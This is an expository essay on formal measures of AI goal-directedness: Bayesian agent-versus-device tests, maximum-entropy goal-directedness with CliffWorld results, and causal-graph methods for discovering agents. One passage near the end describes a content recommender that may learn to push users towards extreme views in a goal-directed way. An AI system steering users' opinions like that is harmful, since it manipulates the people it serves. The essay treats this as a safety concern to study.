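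The same trace can therefore get different verdicts in different grids. Suppose the triangle is already facing right and moves right ten times, with an empty cell in front of it each time. With one context and ten identical actions, the device formula gives $6 \cdot 10!/13! = 1/286$.

In one grid, the magenta balloon is twelve squares to the right of the start, in the same row, with nothing in between, so moving right is the only best action for that goal at every step. The goal has weight 1/4, so $M_g$ is at least $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac1{11} = 1/44$, and the probability that the trace came from an agent is at least 0.87. In another grid, there are no walls nearby and all four balloons are to the left of the start. Moving right is never a best action there, and there are always at least two actions that aren't best, so each goal gives the trace a probability of at most $\tfrac{1}{11} \cdot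 2^{-10}$. The probability that the trace came from an agent is then at most 0.025.

Only the observer's map differs between the two grids. The observations, the actions and the device side of the comparison are the same. The general definition allows $\mu$ to be an uncertain or mistaken model that the agent updates as it learns, so an observer could also reach different verdicts by attributing different beliefs to the system. In the gridworld, the agent hypotheses assume that the system knows the map.

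### The single choice and the rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. They read the definition as a claim about compression, in which a system is an agent if we can describe its behaviour much more briefly once we know its objective. In a very small problem, such as a single choice between two actions, every policy already has a very short description, so there is nothing left to compress.

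The formulas confirm this for the mouse on the ice, which sees nothing before it moves. With two actions and one context, the device mixture assigns probability $T^+!\,(T-T^+)!/(T+1)!$ to a sequence of $T$ moves with $T^+$ to the right. The agent formula assigns exactly the same probability, whether the goal makes right or left the better move. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore one half after any number of trials, whatever the mouse does.

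The second objection is that the definition considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent when its behaviour is optimal only by accident. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

The ten moves to the right are a similar case, since a puck sliding across ice could equally have made them. If a balloon happens to lie ahead, the probability that the puck is an agent is at least 0.87, and it rises the longer the puck slides towards the balloon.

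A better class of devices would help. "Keeps sliding" is a very short program, so a prior based on description length would give it far more weight than the gridworld mixture does. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan considers this kind of reply for a cap that keeps water in a bottle, which is "more simply described as a rigid object of a certain shape" than as an optimiser. He isn't comfortable with the reply because it would exclude a system that pursues a goal badly, in complicated ways that its source code makes easy to predict, and such a system should presumably still count as an optimiser.

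A defender of Orseau and colleagues can reply that their probability is subjective, meant to reflect the observer's background knowledge, and that they never claimed to find a fact about the system alone. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) takes the same view of agency in general, that whether a system is an agent always depends on the observer. An observer who knows about rocks can replace the assumption of equal odds with a strong prior that a rock is a device. For the mouse on the ice, one half seems right if the evidence favours neither description.

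The verdict also depends on the evidence, and a single trace can cover varied conditions. For example, a mouse that can see the cheese might always turn right. If the cheese is on the right for the first ten trials, the two mixtures tie. If it is then on the left for the next ten, the device mixture gives the whole trace a probability of 1/121, while the goal of getting the cheese gives it about 1 in 3.9 million, so the odds become 32,000 to 1 in favor of a device. Similarly, a rock would no longer count as having a goal if it stayed put while the pipe around it widened.

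I think this answers the charge that the definition can't tell a rock from an agent, but it requires the observer to collect the evidence that Kenton and colleagues build into their definition. A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* makes a related complaint about defining agency by predictability. Arguments about AI risk depend on a system behaving in a novel way once it is deployed, and they use its agency to explain that behaviour. If being an agent only means that a goal reliably predicts the system's behaviour, we still need to explain why the goal predicts it.

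## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness: a score for a policy in one model

Orseau and colleagues judge a system from one trace. MacDermott and colleagues also rely on prediction, but they start from the whole policy. Their score, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better a given goal predicts the policy's actions than a uniform guess among the available actions does. MEG isn't a probability that the system is an agent, and it involves no comparison with devices.

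The observer uses a single causal model, which includes the policy's decisions, the information available to the policy before each decision, and the variables that the decisions affect. The observer then hypothesizes that the decisions serve some utility function $\mathcal{U}$.

### The most random policy at each level of success

To predict behaviour from a goal, MacDermott and colleagues use the *principle of maximum entropy*, which they take from Edwin Jaynes. The principle is to choose the most random distribution that meets the known requirements, since anything less random would build in extra assumptions. Here the only requirement is a level of expected utility. Predicting that the system always takes the best action would be too strict, because a single mistake would refute the hypothesis that it has the goal. The entropy of a policy is the expected value of $-\log \pi(d \mid \text{what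 the policy sees})$, summed over its decisions. It is zero for a deterministic policy and highest for a uniformly random one.

The calculation has three steps.

1. Find every *attainable* expected utility, meaning every number $u$ such that some policy has expected utility exactly $u$.
2. For each $u$, find the policy (or policies) with the highest entropy among those with expected utility $u$. Collect these for all $u$ into a set $\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}$, which covers every level of competence from the worst possible to the best.
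3. Find the member of this set that best predicts the policy $\pi$, and subtract the score of a uniform guess.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{m} \in \Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi^{m}(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

The sum runs over the decisions $D$. The policy sees the variables with arrows into $D$, written $\mathbf{Pa}_D$, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options at $D$. The expectation is over what happens when $\pi$ itself is acting. All logarithms are natural.

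The follower moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the utilities are still +1 and −1. With one decision, each maximum-entropy policy moves towards the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$ for some *rationality parameter* $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$, it moves either way with equal probability. The maximum-entropy policy that best predicts the follower also has probability 0.8, so $e^{2\beta} = 4$ and $\beta = \ln 2$. (MacDermott and colleagues label this policy with an expected utility of 0.8, which is actually its probability of getting the cheese; its expected utility is 0.6.) The expected log probability of the follower's move is then $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. A uniform prediction has an expected log probability of $\ln \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$, so the follower's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an MEG of $0 - (-0.69) =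 0.69$.

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Probability of going to the cheese | Expected utility | Best $\beta$ | MEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |

We can read the score as the average evidence one trial provides for the goal over pure chance. Over 20 trials, the follower's 0.19 per trial adds up to typical odds of about 47 to 1. For the mouse that never misses, the odds are $2^{20}$ to 1, or about a million to 1.

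An observer who has only recorded traces can average over them instead of taking the expectation. With few traces, this estimate tends to be too high because the observer fits $\beta$ to the same traces, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. After one trial of a mouse that picks its direction by coin flip, the estimate is 0.69 whichever way the mouse went, because for either move there is a $\beta$ that predicts it perfectly. The error shrinks with more traces.

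### Decisions in sequence

When a policy makes several decisions, it has to account for how each action affects later ones. MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for *Markov decision processes*, in which the policy observes the current state $S_t$ before each action, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The utility is the sum of the amounts $U_t$ from each step.

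To find the maximum-entropy policies, we work backwards. The value $Q_n(d \mid s)$ of an action at the last step is just the expected utility at that step. At earlier steps,

$$Q_t(d \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{t+1}(d' \mid S_{t+1})\big) \,\middle|\, d, s\right].$$

For large positive $\beta$, the second term is close to the value of the best next action. For smaller $\beta$, it also depends on the worse actions that the policy will sometimes choose. The *soft-optimal policy* $\pi_\beta$ chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q_t(d \mid s))$, and is uniform at $\beta = 0$. MacDermott and colleagues prove that each attainable expected utility has exactly one maximum-entropy policy, and that it has this form, with $\beta$ infinite at the highest and lowest attainable utilities. Searching the whole set therefore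 only requires varying $\beta$.

The slope of the predictive accuracy tells us which way to adjust it:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\beta(D_t \mid S_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\mathcal{U}].$$

We raise $\beta$ if the real policy does better than the model and lower it if the policy does worse. The accuracy is a concave function of $\beta$, so this search can't get stuck on a lower peak.

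The slope formula is easy to check for a single decision. There, $\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)$ equals $\beta Q(d \mid s)$ minus $\log \sum_{d'} \exp(\beta Q(d' \mid s))$. Differentiating the first term gives the value of the action taken, and differentiating the second gives the average value under $\pi_\beta$. Taking the expectation over $\pi$ yields the difference above. With several decisions, the logarithm subtracted at each step cancels, in expectation, against the same logarithm inside the previous step's $Q$. What remains is

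$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\beta(D_t \mid S_t)\right] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] - \Lambda(\beta),$$

where $\Lambda(\beta)$ depends on the environment and the utility function but not on $\pi$.

So when the utility function is known, MEG depends on the policy only through its expected utility. Two policies that do equally well get the same score, however differently they act. Moreover, the slope is zero at the best finite $\beta$, so the best-predicting policy has the same expected utility $u$ as $\pi$, and

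$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \sum_{D} \log |\mathrm{dom}(D)| - H\big(\pi^{\text{maxent}}_{u}\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy. The extreme cases follow by taking limits. MEG is thus the amount of randomness that any policy must give up to do as well (or as badly) as this one does. For the follower, that is 0.69 − 0.50. The score increases with expected utility above the level of the uniform policy and decreases below it.

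### Scale, bounds and influence

A utility function has no natural unit or zero point. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent them by a utility function $u$, but $au + b$ represents them equally well for any $a > 0$ (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

 MEG has the matching property. If we double the utility function, the best $\beta$ halves, and the predicting policy stays the same.

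This is an advantage over Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy framework, from which MacDermott and colleagues adapted their method. Researchers use Ziebart's framework for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a goal from behaviour. If we insert a known utility function into the framework's model policy, $\beta$ stays at 1. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the expected log probability is then −0.13, and doubling the utility raises it to −0.018, although the goal is the same. For the follower, doubling the utility lowers it from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a coin flip would score.

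MEG also stays the same when $a$ is negative, even though a negative $a$ reverses the goal. A mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, just as the follower does, and a mouse that never gets the cheese scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score reflects how unlikely the policy's performance is to be accidental, and that consistently missing the cheese is not accidental. They suggest that anyone who wants a signed score make it negative whenever the policy does worse than the uniform one.

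The score is never negative, because the maximum-entropy set always includes the uniform policy, and using that policy as the predictor gives a score of zero. The upper bound is $\sum_D \log |\mathrm{dom}(D)|$, since no prediction can have a log probability above zero. A policy reaches this bound if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. If several actions are equally good, choosing one of them is weaker evidence of a goal. The bound grows with the number of decisions, so a raw score of 5 could be high in a short problem and low in a long one.

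A policy scores zero for any utility function whose value its decisions cannot affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the maximum-entropy set contains only the uniform policy. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that the definition is too permissive, because in a grid without cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They concede in a footnote that MEG is zero there, but argue that since zero is also the highest possible score, all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true, but a score of zero for all of them seems right.

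The score is also zero in the variant with a black hole, where the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it moves. The proof assumes only that every policy has the same expected utility, so it applies whether or not the graph has an arrow from the move to the outcome. If the utility function also depends on the mouse's route, the score can be positive, but then the mouse can affect what it supposedly cares about.

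### When the goal is unknown

When an observer suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know which one, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. The class can consist of all functions of some chosen *target variables*. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, scale invariance leaves only three cases: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and indifference. The sign of the score no longer matters, because the class contains the opposite of every goal.

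Target variables can include ones that the decisions don't affect. Suppose a robot mouse hears "left" or "right" equally often and always goes to the square named. If the only target variable is the square where it ends up, the robot scores zero, because it ends up on each side half the time, as a random mouse would. If the instruction is also a target variable, a utility function can reward a match between the two, and the robot scores 0.69.

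The score becomes trivial when the set of targets is too rich. Suppose utility can depend on both the observation and the action. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every action nonzero probability, we can set the utility of action $d$ after observation $s$ to $\log \pi(d \mid s)$. The soft-optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ is then $\pi$, and no model can predict $\pi$ better than $\pi$ itself. The score becomes the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of $\pi$, so it measures only how predictable the policy is, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum. This is a graded version of Rohin Shah's argument, described in the *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that we would learn little from computing a language model's MEG with respect to the text it outputs.

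Their remedy is to choose targets, such as the environment's states, that exclude the actions. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative.

Leaving out the actions isn't always enough, because other variables may reveal them. The instruction and the final square together show which way the robot mouse went. A robot that goes left whatever it hears therefore also scores 0.69 for these targets, with a utility function that favours the left square after either instruction. A robot that always disobeys scores 0.69 too. To single out obedience, the observer has to restrict the utility functions as well as the variables. A score may also be misleadingly low if the policy aims at something that nobody thought to measure.

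When the class of utility functions is a neural network, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along with $\beta$, again by comparing averages under the real policy with averages under the model. This search can get stuck at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes the agent an extra square up with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-utility version, they defined the utility function over states with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 256 units.

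In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured the MEG of an optimal policy for each size.

| Squares in the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

They conclude that the known-utility score falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. However, the last figure rises. The definition allows this because an optimal policy's score depends on how much choice remains among the best policies. Suppose three actions have utilities 1, 1 and 0. An optimal policy can choose either of the first two, so it scores $\ln 3 - \ln 2 \approx 0.41$. If the first action's utility rises to 2, success becomes easier, but only that action is now optimal, and choosing it scores $\ln 3 \approx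 1.10$. A fourth goal square could have had a similar effect.

The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares. It therefore looks like a policy rewarded only for reaching those squares, which is a harder goal to achieve by accident. In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. If the network can represent the true reward, the true maximum can't be below the known-utility score, so the search probably failed to find it.

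The other experiment used ε-greedy policies, which act at random with a frequency set by $\varepsilon$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Known utility | Unknown utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. The gap between the columns is more surprising, because at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the network learned a utility function that predicts the policy far better than the reward for which the policy was mostly optimal.

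A likely reason is that soft-optimal policies make mistakes less often when more utility is at stake, while an ε-greedy policy errs at the same rate everywhere, even at the edge of a cliff. Suppose a mouse makes two separate choices, one worth ±1 and one worth ±10, and gets each wrong one time in ten. Its MEG for these stakes is 0.46, because the soft-optimal policy with the same expected utility is nearly random in the small choice. For a utility function with equal stakes, its MEG is 0.74. So if a system's errors don't follow the soft-optimal pattern, the goal with the highest MEG can differ from the one the system pursues.

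### Skill, chance and the choice of model

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that approaches like MEG often equate goal-directedness with task performance, which arguably says more about capability. For a known utility function in a Markov decision process, the derivation above bears them out, since the score depends on nothing about the policy except its expected utility. They propose to measure how fully a system uses the capabilities it has:

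$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Here $R$ is the total reward, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\pi_c$ ranges over policies with the same capabilities as the system. A policy scores 1 if it makes full use of these capabilities and below 0 if it does worse than random. The follower's GD is 0.6 if it could get the cheese every time, and 1 if 0.8 is the best it can do.

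MEG can account for some limits on capability if the model includes them. Suppose the mouse smells the cheese rather than seeing it, the smell indicates the right direction 80% of the time, and the mouse always follows it. If the graph includes the smell as the mouse's observation, following it is the only optimal policy and scores 0.69. Limits on reasoning are harder to represent this way.

To estimate capabilities, Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, using measurements with random errors of about 10% of a block's height. They also had the model estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate how tall a tower it could have built. Most of the eight models they tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements.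 Motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

MEG's baseline is also a problem. A uniform guess is easy to beat, and beating it doesn't show that a goal is the best available explanation. The marble in the bowl can be modelled as observing which side of the bowl it is on and then deciding whether to roll left or right. It always rolls towards the bottom, so its MEG for getting there is 0.69, the same as that of a mouse that never misses the cheese. Dennett's criterion and Orseau and colleagues' devices both allow for a simpler mechanical description of the marble. MEG doesn't, and the observer has to decide which variables are worth treating as decisions.

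Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as wanting cheese from wanting a particular piece of cheese. MEG often can't do this within one model, because two utility functions that give every policy the same expected utility produce the same maximum-entropy set and hence the same scores. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and isn't an objective property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this when they describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. But the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion once the variables, the environment and the class of utility functions are fixed.

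As with Orseau and colleagues' method, the observer needs the environment as well as the recorded behaviour. The score weights its predictions by how often the policy meets each situation in that one environment, so changing the environment can change the score.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a system's internal workings might identify its goals more robustly, and they plan to apply MEG to utility functions defined over a neural network's hidden states. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that networks contain goals that could be found this way. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence, since the information may be present in a form the classifier cannot detect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language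 Model Agents* (2026) compares a language-model agent's moves in grid worlds with an optimal policy and probes the agent's internal representations. It also changes the environments in controlled ways to test whether the agent's pursuit of its goal generalises.

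## Mechanised causal graphs: agents as systems that adapt to a changed environment

To compute MEG, an observer takes a policy as given and checks how well a goal predicts it. Kenton and colleagues instead ask whether the system would have adapted its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and count it as an agent if so. In their example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if its customers were more sensitive to price and it knew this. The firm must have a chance to find out, though. If it kept the same price because nobody had told it that its customers had changed, this wouldn't show that it isn't an agent.

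This definition is informal, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues still introduced it with the word "roughly" when the paper appeared in a journal in 2023 as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*. The exact version is a procedure that runs a series of experiments on a causal model and applies a rule to identify agents from the results.

### Mechanism variables and terminal edges

A *structural causal model* has an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and a random input. A *mechanised* structural causal model divides its variables into *object-level* variables and *mechanism* variables. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion. For the mouse on the ice, these are its choice $D$, the position $X$ where it ends up, and its utility $U$. Each has one mechanism variable of its own, written with a tilde. $\widetilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision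 rule, $\widetilde{X}$ is the probability $p = 0.75$ that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and $\widetilde{U}$ is the probability $q = 0.9$ that the cheese is on the right.

Causal modellers often assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, the same physical law relates temperature to altitude in flat and mountainous countries. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between mechanisms to represent adaptation. An arrow from $\widetilde{U}$ to $\widetilde{D}$ means that changing the odds on the cheese can change the mouse's decision rule. The arrow runs against the order of events in a trial, since the mouse moves before it gets the cheese. This is possible because the rule responds to the odds rather than to the outcome of the current trial. Unlike arrows between object-level variables, arrows between mechanisms can form loops, as when two firms each set prices in response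 to the other's pricing policy.

A decision rule may respond to a mechanism because the agent cares about that variable for its own sake, or only because of what the variable leads to. The mouse cares about the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. To tell these cases apart, Kenton and colleagues use a *structural mechanism intervention*, which sets the mechanism of a variable $V$ so that $V$ no longer depends on its object-level causes $\mathbf{Pa}_V$:

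$$P(V \mid \mathbf{Pa}_V, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{V} = \tilde{v})) = P(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{V} = \tilde{v})).$$

Because the intervention is on a mechanism, the agent can learn that the connection is gone. An arrow, or *edge*, from $\widetilde{W}$ to $\widetilde{V}$ is *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

1. $\widetilde{V}$ can still respond to $\widetilde{W}$ when structural interventions cut $W$ off from everything it directly affects.
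2. $\widetilde{V}$ never responds to $\widetilde{W}$ when structural interventions cut $V$ off from everything it directly affects.

$W$ matters for its own sake if $V$ still responds when $W$ has no effect on other variables. If the response disappears when $V$ has no effect on other variables, then $V$ was responding because of its effects.

### Experiments on the mouse

Kenton and colleagues find the arrows by *leave-one-out* discovery. To test for an arrow from $W$ to $V$, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed by intervention, changes $W$, and checks whether the distribution of $V$ changes. If it does for at least one setting of the other variables, there is an arrow. The method works even when the graph contains loops.

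The mouse's model has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. Seven of them have arrows. Two are the object-level arrows from $D$ to $X$ and from $X$ to $U$. There is no arrow from $D$ to $U` because, once the mouse's position is fixed, its choice doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. Each of the three mechanisms also has an arrow to its own variable. The last two arrows run from $\widetilde{X}$ and $\widetilde{U}$ to the decision rule $\widetilde{D}$.

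We can see why by calculating what the mouse gains by going right. It gets the cheese with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ if it chooses right and $(1-p)q + p(1-q)$ if it chooses left. The difference simplifies to

$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Right is therefore better when $p$ and $q$ are both above one half or both below it, and left is better when one is above and the other below.

| $p$ | $q$ | Advantage of going right | Best choice |
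| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.4 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.4 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | −0.4 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | either |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | either |

With $q$ at 0.9, lowering $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the mouse switch to the left, so there is an arrow from $\widetilde{X}$ to $\widetilde{D}$. With $p$ at 0.75, lowering $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 has the same effect, so there is also an arrow from $\widetilde{U}$ to $\widetilde{D}$. A smaller change might not reveal an arrow. If $p$ fell only to 0.6, right would still be better and the mouse would keep its rule.

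The last four rows show which of these arrows is terminal. Setting $q$ to 0.5 is a structural intervention on $U$, since the mouse then gets the cheese half the time wherever it ends up. Its two choices are then equally good at every value of $p$, so the mouse stops responding to the ice, and the arrow from $\widetilde{X}$ is not terminal. Setting $p$ to 0.5 is a structural intervention on $X$, since the mouse then ends up on either side with equal probability whatever it chooses. It then has no reason to respond to the odds on the cheese, as condition 2 requires of the arrow from $\widetilde{U}$. This arrow also meets condition 1, because $U$ affects nothing else, so there is nothing to cut. The arrow from $\widetilde{U}$ is therefore the only terminal arrow in the graph.

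Running these experiments on a real mouse would take a lot of work. To measure a decision rule, the experimenter has to wait until the mouse has finished learning and then record many trials (strictly speaking, infinitely many). In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum post about the paper, Zachary Kenton guessed that the algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But as written, the algorithm may also have to go through every setting of the remaining variables for each pair, and the number of settings grows exponentially.

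### From arrows to agents

A second algorithm converts the result into a *game graph*, in which every object-level variable is labelled as a decision, a utility or a chance variable. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm identifies $D$ as a decision, $U$ as the corresponding utility and $X$ as a chance variable. It does this without prior information that the mouse makes decisions or wants cheese. In a chain of physical variables whose mechanisms don't respond to one another, the algorithm finds no agents.

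A mechanism can respond to another without serving a purpose. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to get clicks, and that might learn to push users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. Tom Everitt and others had proposed to prevent this by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. But if engineers fit the model to past clicks, then a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions changes the data and hence the predictions. So there is an arrow from the mechanism of the users' later opinions to the mechanism of the predicted clicks. The predicted clicks affect nothing else in the graph, so there are no effects to cut off and the response remains. The arrow is therefore not terminal, and the algorithm correctly doesn't label the predicted clicks as a decision.

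The arrow still matters for safety because the recommendation rule responds to the mechanism for predicted clicks, which in turn responds to how recommendations change people. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may be influencing its users' opinions in a goal-directed way after all. The game graph doesn't show this because it leaves out the arrows between mechanisms.

Which variables count as decisions and utilities also depends on which other variables the model includes. Suppose an observer models only the mouse's choice and the mouse's position, while the cheese, which is left out, stays on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse still changes its rule when the ice starts reversing its moves. Position now affects nothing else in the graph, so the algorithm labels it a utility, and the mouse appears to want to be in the right square. If the observer leaves out the choice instead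 of the cheese, the distribution of the mouse's position responds to the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the algorithm labels position a decision. The number of agents can change too, as it does in Kenton and colleagues' model of a learning system with separate "actor" and "critic" parts.

They accept this, and say the labels are meaningful only relative to a choice of variables. This seems tolerable for the mouse, since wanting to be on the right is a fair description of it as long as the cheese is usually there. MacDermott and colleagues object that a utility should be a mental state that the observer hypothesises, as in MEG, and not a variable in the model.

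### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms find the correct game graph under five assumptions.

1. Draw a link from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it affects, other than through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected cluster must then contain all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each.
2. After any intervention on the mechanisms, every agent makes the best choice in every situation that could arise, given what the other agents do.
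3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good decision rules without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes through any deterministic function.

According to Theorem 1, if a system is a game that satisfies these assumptions, the algorithms recover its arrows, the type of each variable, and which decisions and utilities belong to which agent.

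The proof that every decision gets the right label is constructive. It starts with a decision and a utility that the decision affects. The experimenter makes each variable on the path between them copy the one before, so that the agent gets 1 for one option and 0 for the other. A rational agent chooses the option worth 1. The experimenter then inverts the last function on the path, and the agent switches. If the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, all options are equally good and the agent has no reason to switch. The arrow from the utility's mechanism to the decision rule is therefore terminal.

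The proof that nothing else is labelled a decision is much shorter, because Assumption 4 already rules that out. Kenton and colleagues describe Assumption 4 as a weak form of the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent. It may well be reasonable, but it means the theorem assumes, rather than shows, that only agents adapt in this way.

Kenton and colleagues discuss two kinds of system that violate Assumption 1. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to infer from the person's actions, and both have the same utility. The algorithm treats all their decisions as those of a single agent. In the second kind, two agents each make a choice that affects the other's utility, but one of them can affect its own utility only by influencing the other's policy. The algorithm labels this agent's decision and utility as chance. An agent that made two unrelated decisions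 for two unrelated utilities would also violate the assumption, and the algorithm would count it as two agents, since no experiment could distinguish it from two agents.

Without Assumption 3, the algorithm can miss an agent, as the mouse on the ice shows. Suppose the mouse makes the best choice whenever one choice is better, and heads for the side where the cheese is more likely to be when its choice makes no difference. This habit doesn't reduce its chance of getting the cheese. But its rule now responds to $q$ even when $p$ is 0.5 and its choice has no effect on where it ends up. The arrow from $\widetilde{U}$ therefore fails condition 2 and loses its terminal label, so the algorithm doesn't identify the mouse as an agent, even though it acts optimally in every environment.

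Without Assumption 5, the experimenter might not be able to change the environment enough. If $p$ and $q$ can only vary between 0.6 and 1, going right is always better. The mouse never changes its rule, so the algorithm again finds no agent.

The algorithm assumes less about rationality. It needs only one intervention that makes a decision rule respond in the right way, so it can detect an agent that does badly in many situations. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the algorithm finds a decision, although it may then also find decisions that aren't there. The model must include a utility that the decision affects, or a variable on the causal path to one, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. Some available intervention must also change which policy is best, in a way that the agent's policy can respond to.

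A third algorithm does the reverse. It takes a game graph and predicts which mechanisms each decision rule should respond to. A modeller who has drawn a game graph by guesswork can check it by comparing these predictions with experiments.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room instead of warming it. An existing thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

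The same reasoning explains why Kenton and colleagues count a training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A frozen policy's decision rule $\widetilde{D}$ stays the same under every intervention on the other mechanisms, so leave-one-out discovery finds no arrows into $\widetilde{D}$. The algorithm labels $D$ a decision only if one of those arrows is terminal, so it doesn't label $D$ a decision here. This derivation uses only the fact that the policy is frozen, so it applies equally to a jammed switch and to a program that wins every game of Go.

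It also applies to the mouse that sees the cheese and always goes to it, which has the highest possible MEG. If one such mouse can still learn and another can't, only the first is an agent. Yet the two behave identically even when the experimenter changes how often the cheese is on the left, because "go where the cheese is" is the best rule whatever the odds. Their behaviour differs only if the experimenter changes what their moves lead to, for example by giving them cheese only when they go to the empty square. The mouse that can learn then starts going to the empty square, and the other does not.

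Kenton and colleagues concede that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient. But they consider it an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. The thermostat is a good example, because how it was made explains why it turns the heater on when the room is cold.

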